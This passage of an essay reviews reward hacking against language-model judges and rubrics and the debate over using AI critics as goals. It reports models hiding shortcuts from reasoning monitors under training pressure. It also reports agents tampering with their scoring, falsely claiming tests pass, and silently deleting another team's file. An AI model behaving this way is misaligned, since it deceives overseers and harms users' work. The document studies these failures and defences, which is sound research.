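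Newer judges also resisted most of these patterns. Qwen3.8-27B accepted one on 1.5% of the problems, another on 0.4%, and none of the rest. Lyu and colleagues calculated that its highest exposure would be far too low for exploitation and didn't train against it. But a slightly earlier model, Qwen3.6-35B, accepted one of the 14 patterns, a nearly empty answer, on 85% of the problems while rejecting almost everything else.

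### Training pressure on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this reasoning for signs of reward hacking. Those signs can become misleading if training also puts pressure on the reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates this effect from an existing training run.

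During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving much better. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

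In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The original run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages are weak evidence about released versions of Gemini.

This closely resembles the robot that sweeps a broken vase behind a curtain. When training discourages visible evidence of a fault, an agent can either correct the fault or stop showing the evidence, and leaving a few words out of the reasoning was probably easier than correcting the fault.

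### From written answers to actions

In the four teams' experiments, the judge could read everything it had to grade. Unstated constraints on an agent's actions usually concern things outside the text, such as a vase or another person's files, so some of the findings apply better than others to judging actions.

Rubrics for agents' tasks probably have the same imbalance, because most unstated constraints are about what must not happen. A rubric for moving a box across a room would have obvious criteria for where the box ends up, but no complete list of what should stay intact. A general criterion such as "nothing was damaged" relies on the judge to notice damage, which GPT-4V did unreliably in household videos.

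An agent can mislead a judge with unsupported claims of success when the judge relies on the agent's own account. A coding agent that reports "all tests pass" without running them makes the same kind of unsupported claim as Wang, Shi and colleagues' student, which said it had given a derivation. A judge that runs the tests itself is harder to fool this way, and agents' work allows more such checks than a medical answer does. But the judge still has to check the right things, since a test suite won't reveal that the agent deleted a colleague's notes.

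Actions may be safer to reward than text in one respect, because training reinforces an exploit only if the agent happens to try it often enough. A language model can easily write a flattering phrase by chance, but hiding a broken vase takes a sequence of movements that an untrained robot may never complete. This protection will probably weaken with more capable agents, which can plan a sequence of steps and carry it out on the first attempt.

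Direct tests of agents show large differences between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results that the AI safety firm Gray Swan published in December 2026. The test covers 25 scenarios in which an agent can tamper with its scoring, defeat the purpose of the task or cross a boundary. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. In one case, an agent broke a rule that most people would think too obvious to mention. It had to free up space in a shared store, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

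The low rates for the best models are good evidence that extensive training can produce an agent that rarely cheats. They are weaker evidence about language-model judges, because the tests measure finished models and don't separate the effects of the different rewards used to train them.

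## Ways to make a critic harder to exploit

When developers notice an actor exploiting a rubric, the simplest response is to add a criterion against the trick. Mahmoud and colleagues mention earlier work that did this after models began evaluating their own answers at length to fool the judge. The new criterion may only lead to another exploit, as it did in two of Lyu and colleagues' runs. More general remedies change the criteria as a whole, the critic, how the actor is optimized, or who makes the final decision.

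### Varying and repairing the criteria

A fixed rubric is easier to exploit because the actor can learn to satisfy the same criteria every time. Many criteria are also generic, such as "well-organized", so one stock layout can earn reward on thousands of prompts. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a new random subset of each rubric's criteria at every training step. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria to keep their rewards comparable.

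Qwen3-8B trained on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both marked the actor's answers to separate test questions against the full rubrics. The table gives the average scores for steps 400 to 600 and the highest score Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave at any point.

| | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, training judge | 68.5 | 67.9 | 68.5 |
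| Medicine, stronger judge | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, stronger judge's highest score | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Science, training judge | 87.6 | 86.7 | 86.9 |
| Science, stronger judge | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, stronger judge's highest score | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |

Dropout barely changed the training judge's scores, so a developer relying on them would have seen no benefit. It raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. It slowed the decline in those scores but didn't stop it. In science, they fell 21.5 points from their peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained to define a good answer. Nearly all these figures come from single runs, and the best dropout rate varied with the size of the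 actor.

Dropout takes one line of code and no extra calls to the judge. Its main weakness is that criteria can overlap. If three criteria reward the same layout and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping whole groups, which raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Dropout can't add missing criteria, so it won't protect the vase if no criterion in the rubric concerns it.

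RubricArmor, described in *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), looks for such omissions before training begins. A language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault. One rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only the name of the city, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks. A second model confirms that the fault matters, and a third rewrites the rubric. The system keeps the new version only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves. It repeats the process for up to seven rounds per question.

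Across nine test sets, the repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing out a complete bad answer.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three small actors on the repaired rubrics, and these rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Qwen2.5-3B's length-adjusted win rate was 24.3%, compared with 22.8% using the best rival method's rubrics and 15.6% before training. They call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because padding an answer doesn't help much when the score is adjusted for length. A direct test would track a stronger judge's scores through a long training run, as the study of Rubric Dropout did.

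The method suits unstated constraints because the attacking model searches for what is missing from the rubric. But it can add a fault to the rubric only if the attacking model finds it and the quality judge detects it, and each rubric takes many model calls.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested how often generated rubrics have exploitable gaps. They wrote 169 tasks that demand a conclusion the supplied documents can't support, so an honest answer has to point this out. For each task, one model writes a rubric. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scores both that answer and an honest one. Each task has a certificate listing what an honest answer may and may not claim. The rubric fails if the attacking answer violates the certificate but scores at least as high as the honest one.

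One task required the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents report no prevention trials. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", which confuses missing evidence with evidence of no effect. The attacking answer scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Rubrics from eleven models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on the model. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the rates were 36% to 98%. For three of the models, Qin and colleagues added an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence. Failure rates on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36%, and from 67% to 49%, so a better prompt did not solve the problem. Rubrics that followed the certificates never failed on the same 45 tasks.

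The absolute failure rates depend heavily on which model checks the answers. In a variant where GPT-5.5 wrote the attacks, Qin and colleagues kept the rubrics, answers and scores the same and changed only the model that compared the answers with the certificates. The failure rate was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with a Gemini model and 76% with a GPT model.

### Stronger judges and judges that need evidence

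In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a more accurate judge kept wrong credits from becoming more common, but the rubric still led to worse answers. More accurate judges can also be expensive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o-mini, so Yang, Guo and colleagues used it only for periodic checks. Auditing exposure before training, as Lyu and colleagues did, can help a developer choose between affordable judges.

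Another option is to require the judge to identify the part of the answer it is rewarding. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever satisfied a given criterion, leaving the generic statements in place. After the deletions, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0% of the criteria it had accepted before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8%.

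A judge that must quote the relevant passage should be harder to fool this way, because a simple program can check that the quotation appears in the answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare their trained actors under this rule, but did not use such a judge to provide the reward in training. An actor trained on such a judge might learn to write sentences that are easy to quote but have little substance.

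Fan and Yoon did train a model on scores from a related judge. For each criterion, the judge scores whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports that content. Only the lowest of the three scores counts. Together with several other changes, training on this judge raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical test with known answers, from 72.4% under ordinary GRPO to 78.4%. Removing the evidence checks lowered scores on two other tests by 1.2 and 2.6 points. These are modest effects from single runs.

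### Critics that change with the actor

MetaRubric also revises the rubric during training, in response to the actor's latest answers. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location" if the actor has been earning credit by remarking that guidelines vary by region. It accepts a revision only if it makes the judge's verdicts on separate answers agree better with a reference panel's. By the end of training, it had revised 45% of the criteria for one set of medical conversations.

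Fan and Yoon then trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B on the final rubrics, without further revision. It scored 9.0 on a hard medical benchmark, compared with 8.8 for the untrained model, 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with the initial rubrics, and 13.0 for the full method. The revised rubrics apparently suited one actor's faults at one stage of its training and weren't better in general. This counts against repairing a critic once and reusing it for every later actor.

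Some systems also retrain the models that produce the verdicts. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) compares several of them. One uses labelled preferences to update the rubric writer and the judge in alternation. Another switches between training the actor and training the rubrics every 50 steps. A third uses the same network as both the actor and the rubric writer.

Shan and Shao warn that such systems risk feedback loops and criteria that drift from their original meaning. An actor and a critic that learn only from each other could converge on the same mistake. Preventing this requires someone to keep supplying reliable labels from outside the loop for the actor's newest behaviour.

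### Several judges with the same blind spots

Before rubrics became common, researchers tried to make reward models harder to exploit by training several and combining their scores pessimistically. They used the lowest score, or subtracted a penalty from the average when the models disagreed. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) recounts that experiments by Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found less overoptimization with such ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that some errors were shared by every model in an ensemble and remained exploitable.

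To see why, write judge j's error on a plan as a shared part c and an individual part u_j:

e_j = c + u_j

Averaging J judges leaves an error of c + (u₁ + … + u_J)/J. The individual errors u_j tend to cancel, but the shared error c stays the same however many judges there are. Taking the lowest score also leaves c, plus the smallest u_j. A penalty for disagreement applies only where the individual errors differ. If all the judges overlook the vase behind the curtain, they agree, so the penalty is zero.

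Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal how much all the judges overrate a plan, because the scores would be the same if the plan really were better by that amount. A search for high scores favours plans that all the judges overrate by a lot, so agreement between judges becomes weaker evidence of a good plan as the search goes on.

If the judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then J judges are worth about

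J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine leading models from seven developers, which had to judge how one sentence bears on another. The formula gives 2.2 independent judges, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could bring it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In three sets of data, the best single judge did about as well as the majority vote or better.

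Models trained on similar text and human preferences share blind spots, so variety helps most if it starts early in training. According to Afrin and Shihab, Eisenstein and colleagues got more benefit from reward models that differed before their final training stage than from models that differed only in that stage. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges whose training differed only in its random seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. But using different model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors, and ten judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

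Afrin and Shihab also tested pessimism directly. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and 44 of the problems had at least one correct answer. Selecting by the plain average of five judges found a correct answer for 12 problems. The two pessimistic methods, the lowest-score rule and the disagreement penalty, each found 13, and the best single judge found 9. On this evidence, five judges are somewhat better than one but use roughly five times the compute, and pessimism adds little.

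### Limiting how hard the actor optimizes

A developer can also leave the critic alone and search less hard for its errors. The most common way is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Shan and Shao give the usual objective as

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where r is the reward, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this gives each answer a probability proportional to

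π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose an exploit appears in one of 1,000 ordinary answers and scores 1 point more than the rest. With β = 0.5, its odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7, and it still appears in less than 1% of answers. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the exploit appears in 96% of answers. The penalty therefore has to be strong relative to the exploit's gain in score, which nobody knows in advance. It also limits rare, excellent answers as much as rare exploits.

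Gao and colleagues found such a penalty no better than stopping training early. The Rubric Dropout experiments suggest that early stopping can help a lot. In science, the stronger judge's score for the run without dropout peaked at 67.5 near step 200, about 10 points above the later average of either dropout run. The training judge's score was still rising then, so it couldn't have revealed the peak. A developer who stops early therefore needs a better judge for occasional checks, and gives up any real improvement that later training would have brought. Any harm that the better judge also misses won't affect the choice of stopping point.

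Quantilization sets a firmer limit on how far an agent can exploit a critic. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed that an agent should rank ordinary plans by score and pick one at random from the top fraction q, rather than take the plan with the highest score. The ordinary plans come from a trusted source, such as a model that imitates people.

If P(x) is the probability of plan x in the ordinary source, the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most P(x)/q. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

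expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected ordinary cost

Suppose one ordinary plan in 1,000 breaks a vase and a broken vase counts as 1 unit of harm. The expected harm from an ordinary plan is then 0.001. With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, and it reaches that limit only if every vase-breaking plan is in the top 1%. If breaking vases is unrelated to the score, the expected harm stays at 0.001.

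This bound holds however wrong the critic's scores are. In the earlier example of 10,000 plans, taking the highest-scoring plan that passed the critic gave a bad result 87% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would draw from the 80 highest-scoring of the 8,040 plans that passed. If the critic's errors are independent, about 3% of the quantilizer's choices would be bad. Even if all 40 bad plans that passed were among the 80, only 50% of its choices would be bad.

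Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because taking the best of n random plans can't make any plan more than n times as likely. Best-of-100 sampling therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Reinforcement learning has no such bound unless the developer adds one.

Quantilizing also limits performance, since with q = 0.01 a brilliant plan becomes at most 100 times as likely. The bound on harm is useless unless the probability of harm from ordinary behavior is much lower than q, and it weakens quickly when the agent quantilizes repeatedly. If the agent quantilizes ten successive decisions separately, with q = 0.01 each time, a harmful sequence could become up to 100¹⁰ times as likely. To keep the factor at 100, the agent has to quantilize over whole plans.

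### Asking a person or an instrument

A critic can also abstain when it is unsure and pass the case to a person. Kohli mentions one such system, Trust or Escalate (Jung and colleagues, 2025), which uses a single model's confidence to decide when to escalate and has provable guarantees. Training an actor against the critic may undermine such guarantees, because rewarding favourable verdicts also reinforces answers that the critic is confidently wrong about.

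A system could also consult people when its judges disagree. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. Under this rule, people would have been consulted on the other 681 items, and the system would still have accepted 29 wrong verdicts.

Even rare abstentions create a lot of human work during training. With 12,500 prompts and eight answers to each, a critic that abstains on 5% of answers would refer 5,000 cases to people. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 400 hours for one pass through the data. People also become careless, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment with permission requests.

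Checks that do not depend on language avoid some of these problems. A force sensor on a robot's arm gives the same reading however the robot describes its work, and Guan and colleagues proposed using sensors to check a critic's claims about a video. However, someone has to build such a check for each constraint, and many constraints can't be measured. Without one, other language models may not be a reliable substitute. Afrin and Shihab tried using two outside judges from different model families as a reference for quality. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no program could check the answer, so it was unclear which judge to believe on those prompts.

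### Actors more capable than their critics

None of these training experiments shows a critic resisting exploitation by a clearly more capable actor. The actors in the Rubric Dropout and RubricArmor tests had at most 8 billion parameters, and a stronger actor might find exploits that they missed.

ImpossibleRubrics comes closest, because its attacker, Opus 5, is much stronger than its judge, Haiku 4.5. The rubrics based on certificates withstood all 45 attacks. A weak judge may therefore be enough if someone has already correctly specified what an acceptable answer can claim, but the critic was supposed to supply that knowledge. Unlike an actor in reinforcement learning, the attacker also did not train on thousands of the judge's verdicts. And with only 45 tasks, the true failure rate could still be about 6%.

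In theory, a weak judge can also save only a limited amount of human effort. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half. The proof concerns measuring a model's performance, not training it, but a developer has to make the same kind of measurement to find out whether training has gone wrong.

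The quantilizer's bound depends on the ordinary plans being safe, not on the critic's ability. Plans from a very capable actor may not be safe. A developer can draw plans from a weaker, trusted source instead, but then the agent can choose only among plans that source might have produced.

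## Whether a critic that can be queried solves the specification problem

A designer who can ask a language model whether an outcome is good no longer has to write down what "good" means. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this makes one part of AI safety much easier than researchers had expected. Several of those researchers replied that they had been worried about something else. Their exchange on the forum LessWrong was partly a dispute over who had said what, but it also raised the more useful question of whether a critic's answers can serve as another system's goal.

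### The argument from GPT-4's answers

Barnett was responding to ideas such as those in a well-known story by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In the story, your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you own a machine that grants wishes. You wish for her to be far from the centre of the building. The machine blows the building up, which throws her clear and kills her. If you add that she must survive, she may come out horribly burned. Yudkowsky argues that a safe wish would have to contain all the judgements you would make about such outcomes, which are finite in number but not necessarily few.

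Barnett's argument has four steps:

1. Researchers at MIRI expected it to be hard to write down a function that ranks outcomes as people would.
2. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, and anyone can ask it.
3. Developers will soon be able to use a similar model that also accepts images as an adequate "human value function", so this part of the problem looks easier than researchers expected.
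4. Making an AI care about that function is a separate problem, which remains unsolved.

Barnett means that GPT-4 understands human values and also usually gives sensible answers that people can read and check. An AI that understood human values perfectly could still lie or stay silent, and then nobody could use its knowledge to rank anything.

The accuracy claim is easiest to defend for outcomes already described in words. In Guan and colleagues' test, GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, later flagged faults in nearly every good household video, though it was much better at comparisons. Newer models may be better at vision, but a function that ranks descriptions still does less than one that ranks the outcomes themselves.

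Much of the discussion was about the first step. Barnett quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote in 2016 that it would not be easy to extract preferences safely from a model of a person. But MIRI warned in its 2017 research agenda that a system clever enough to work out its designers' intentions would not necessarily pursue them. These statements are compatible, because MIRI's researchers expected a superintelligence to understand people but don't seem to have expected a usable approximation of human judgement years earlier. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, concedes that he and Yudkowsky did not predict that AI would become so good with language so early, but denies that their case for pessimism ever depended on AI being bad at it.

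### Knowing what people want and wanting it

Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #33* (2023) reproduces the main part of Yudkowsky's reply, which distinguishes what an AI can predict from what it prefers. Yudkowsky says he used the hidden complexity of wishes to show how much designers would have to get into an AI's preferences. He takes for granted that a superintelligence would predict people's verdicts well, but says this alone would not make it act on them. He compares better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings could be useful parts, but their friction is not the main obstacle.

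Bensinger explains why training might produce accurate beliefs more easily than good preferences. A model that expects vases to bounce will make bad predictions, and the faulty reasoning behind them will probably cause errors elsewhere too, so training tends to correct it. But training may not correct a model that doesn't mind broken vases, because that model may predict everything just as well as one that does mind.

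1a3orn, a pseudonymous commenter, objected that developers choose what training penalizes. If half of the training examples test the model's conduct, training can penalize bad conduct as much as false beliefs. Bensinger replied that an AI might have an unrelated goal, such as calculating digits of pi. It might work out that its trainers want good conduct and behave well for as long as that helps, and it would earn the same reward as an AI with the intended goal. This reply assumes an agent that can plan around its own training, so it applies to much more capable systems than GPT-4.

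1a3orn also expects feedback to become more precise as training goes on. An AI that has learned not to lie can then learn when lying is acceptable, for example to protect someone from the Nazis. But the judge must still be able to tell better behaviour from worse, and one judge in the rubric experiments often gave every answer full marks late in training.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic approached the issue through simplicity. Suppose that several goals would lead to equally good scores in training, and that training favours the one that takes the fewest bits to describe to an agent that already understands the world. If goal g takes L(g) bits, its probability is proportional to

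2^(−L(g))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing "what people value" takes 50 bits and describing "what the graders approve of" takes 30. The agent is then 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely to end up seeking approval as pursuing what people value. If a better understanding of the world cut the two figures to 35 and 15, both goals would be easier to describe, but the odds would be the same. On this account, GPT-4's good answers are encouraging only if they show that human values have become simpler relative to rival goals. Nobody has measured these description lengths, and how strongly training favours simple goals is an open empirical question.

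Other commenters doubted that prediction and preference are so separate in current models. GPT-4 can say what a person would want, and it usually acts accordingly. A year later, Barnett put more weight on this point. The older thought experiments imagined an AI that follows a flawed goal to an extreme, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's side accepted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense. The commenter thought the hard part was making powerful models care robustly, so that they still behave well in new situations and under much stronger optimization. Gray Swan's results from December 2026 give some support to both positions. The best agent rarely cheated or crossed a boundary, but another company's model did so in most cases, and there is little reason to think it knew less about what people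 want.

### Whether a short specification is enough

If human values are complicated, an AI is unlikely to acquire them by luck. Another commenter took Barnett's answer to be that a designer can now refer to those values with a very short program that queries GPT about what is good. Barnett called this a reasonably accurate summary of his position.

Bensinger replied that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers. That program would be just as short, yet nobody thinks it solves much of the problem, and phoning a moral philosopher instead wouldn't help. He asked how, specifically, GPT-4's answers would make a powerful AI safer.

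A reader objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model inside the agent could have access to all the agent's information and judge every step. This difference matters in practice, but Bensinger's main point still holds. A short instruction to consult someone only moves the complexity into the answers, which still have to be right about whatever plans the agent finds.

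Soares made a related objection. In his view, the hard part had always been identifying something that remains good when an AI optimizes for it very hard, rather than knowing that you should call an ambulance when a friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. Barnett answered that GPT-4 could identify such a thing nearly as well as an ordinary person. Soares replied that ordinary people can't do it either, at least not directly, and not in a form that one could connect to a superintelligent optimizer. He thinks sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly.

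The disagreement is over two standards for a function f that approximates the true value V of an outcome x. Under the everyday standard, f is good if f(x) is usually close to V(x). Soares's standard requires that the outcome with the highest f(x) also have a high V(x). An optimizer searches for the highest f(x), which favors outcomes that f overrates, so a function can easily meet the everyday standard and fail Soares's.

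Soares also suggested a loosely related test, in which developers would train a model only on text from before 1990 and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the models then in development to propose an indirect scheme such as Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which roughly means doing what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. Failure would suggest that a model hadn't noticed why naming a goal directly is difficult, though it could still judge everyday outcomes well.

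Mowshowitz agrees that GPT-4's answers are evidence in Barnett's favour, but only limited evidence. He thinks GPT-4 predicts the preferences people would consciously express when giving it feedback with little time to think. For now, that looks a lot like common-sense morality, but he expects it to stop working under much stronger optimization, when the exact objective matters more.

Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better judgement than people have. Yudkowsky has said that by successful alignment he means only that AI doesn't kill everyone. He also prefers trying to enhance human intelligence before building a superintelligence, and Barnett points out that enhanced people wouldn't have superhuman moral judgement either. This is a fair challenge to anyone who blames the danger on the quality of human values. It is weaker against Soares's objection, because a person usually acts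 on their own judgement without searching for cases that would fool it.

### Three possible aims

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, asked Barnett to confirm a concrete version of the plan. Developers would ask a future GPT whether each outcome is good or bad and use its answers to reward an agent on all sorts of tasks. They would also have to fix any remaining bugs and make the agent pursue the intended objective. Kwon and colleagues tried the first half of this plan with GPT-3 on small games.

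Kokotajlo then asked what objective the agent would learn. It might seek outcomes that the critic actually rates highly, outcomes that the critic would rate highly if nobody had interfered with it, or outcomes that are good for people, however the critic rates them. The table applies these aims to a robot that has broken a vase and can either rewrite the critic's software or hide the pieces where the critic never looks.

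| What the robot seeks | Reason to rewrite the critic | Reason to hide the pieces |
|---|---|---|
| A high verdict | Yes | Yes |
| The verdict an untampered critic would give | No | Yes |
| A good outcome | No | No |

Barnett chose the untampered verdict. Kokotajlo thought this could plausibly be enough for safety but remained sceptical, and gave an example of how it could fail. After training, the agent reads a paper containing a passage that fools the critic. A person would find the passage obviously harmful or dishonest, but even an untampered critic would rate it highly. An agent that seeks the untampered verdict therefore has reason to produce the passage.

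Reliably making an agent aim for a good outcome would avoid this, but Kokotajlo thought that being able to do so would amount to solving almost the whole alignment problem. Watching the agent may not reveal which aim it has, because all three aims lead to the same behaviour on any task where the critic is right and the agent can't interfere with it.

Barnett accepted Kokotajlo's description, with several caveats about engineering details, and gave the general strategy a better than 50% chance of working to his satisfaction. He had mainly human-level systems in mind. For superintelligent AI, he conceded that a human-level specification might have "weird bugs" when optimized to the extreme, and that people would still need better ways to supervise work they can't judge themselves. He hopes millions of human-level AIs with good values would help with that.

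Agents well below human level can also exploit a critic, though. Small models learned to exploit rubrics and judges, and this didn't require them to have a high verdict as a goal. Barnett's strategy therefore depends on how well the critic resists exploitation during training, as well as on the finished agent's goals.

### The case against seeking good evaluations

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that nobody should try to build an agent whose goal is to get a good evaluation. In this design, which he calls "grader optimization", an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor's only aim is to find the plan with the highest score. The number of plans grows exponentially with their length, so ten possible actions at each of 20 steps give 10²⁰ plans. The grader must not badly overrate any plan that the actor might find.

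Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. If she made him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard, he would benefit from any trick that convinced her he was. If she made him care about working hard itself, tricking her would achieve nothing, because the work would still not be done. The son who wants good evaluations has a reason to look for his mother's mistakes, which makes the errors that selection already favours much easier to find.

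Turner's argument applies whether or not the agent can tamper with the grader, so it also covers an agent that seeks the untampered verdict. For example, the grade could be how highly Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while. Einstein is dead, so nobody can interfere with him. Turner personally estimated about a 95% chance that developers will not train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about a 90% chance even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor.

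Turner accepts using a critic's grades as rewards in training, because a reward changes how an agent thinks without necessarily becoming its goal. He also says that someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't a grader optimizer, unless getting that feeling is their only goal in life. He expects few problems if an agent can choose only among a small set of actions, but if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart agent to find one that fools the grader.

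He also accepts that a grader can be safe if it approves only one exact plan that its designers wrote down. But such a grader would reject a good plan they didn't think of, and the purpose of a language-model critic is to judge cases nobody listed.

### Objections to Turner's argument

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, agreed that grader optimization has this problem but did not see why the alternative is better. Any method has to transfer information about what is good from people to the AI, and the transfer can go wrong. The mother might raise a son who values difficult challenges instead of hard work and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades fall.

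Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. If one person is fanatical about pink diamonds and another about white ones, superintelligent versions of both would still make diamonds. An agent that wants diamonds can make mistakes about them but doesn't want to fool itself, whereas an agent that wants high grades for its plans looks for the grader's mistakes.

Shah replied that small errors in training can give an agent a different value from the one intended. If a trainer mistakes pictures of diamonds for real diamonds and rewards them, the agent may learn to want pictures, or it may learn to want pretty, transparent rocks and eventually cover the universe in clear quartz. Such an agent sincerely pursues the wrong goal with all its ability, so it doesn't need to fool anyone.

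Turner's diamond example shows that some errors in values are harmless, but not that training will produce only harmless ones. His argument is a good reason not to make a critic's approval an agent's final goal. It doesn't establish that instilling the right goal is easier. Shah would have accepted the weaker conclusion that grader optimization has problems but may still be the best approach. He would still work on oversight methods such as debate between AIs, because they could help people notice when training has instilled a subtly different goal.

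Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, suggested that Turner's real target was simple, fixed graders facing an enormous range of possible plans. A grader could instead compare each plan with a billion graded examples, so that a few wrong examples would hardly matter. Byrnes also argued that an agent with its own idea of diamonds can exploit the difference between that idea and its programmer's, much as a grader optimizer exploits the grader. This conflict is easier to overlook because the programmer is left out of the description.

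After talking with Byrnes, Turner blamed much of the disagreement on unclear writing. He said he had meant to criticize only agents whose main or only goal is the grade, not every agent that uses a grader. This deals with the objection about simple graders but not the gap between the agent's idea of diamonds and the programmer's.

Wei Dai, another participant, worried that if agents that search hardest for high-scoring plans are the most effective, developers who avoid them will lose to those who don't. Turner thinks such agents are less effective because they waste effort defending their evaluations against their own search, whereas a sensible agent would avoid lines of thought likely to mislead it. Dai pointed out that people already try to do this and still invent or join cults. Even an agent that wants to avoid fooling itself may fool itself more often as it considers more ideas.

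### Language models as a source of assumptions

A language model can also help designers work out what a person wants from how the person behaves. Stuart Armstrong had shown earlier that behaviour alone can't settle this if the person may be irrational. Write behaviour as

π = p(R)

where R is what the person wants and p is the way they turn wants into actions. Now imagine a planner p⁻ that always does the worst it can, so that p⁻(R) = p(−R). It follows that

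p⁻(−R) = p(R)

Someone who competently pursues a reward R behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always gets it wrong. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't reliably tell the two apart. The observer has to add what Armstrong calls normative assumptions, for example that people usually act roughly in line with their goals.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, doubted that this matters in practice. He argued that when Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, it would have been absurd to conclude that he was trying to lose. Armstrong agreed, but he had sometimes tried to lose to his young daughter and failed. An observer can't distinguish these cases from the moves alone and has to understand the context.

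In early 2023, Armstrong described two situations to a version of GPT-3. The model's answer was that Kasparov definitely wanted to win when he was playing Deep Blue for $700,000, but probably cared more about encouraging his daughter when he was playing her for the same sum in Monopoly money. Armstrong concluded that language models have learned people's normative assumptions from text and can supply what behaviour alone leaves out.

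These are a few informal examples with obvious answers. A reader who tried the same prompts on the original GPT-3 got imaginative but unhelpful replies. The version Armstrong used had further training on human feedback, so some of the assumptions may have come from OpenAI's choices about that feedback.

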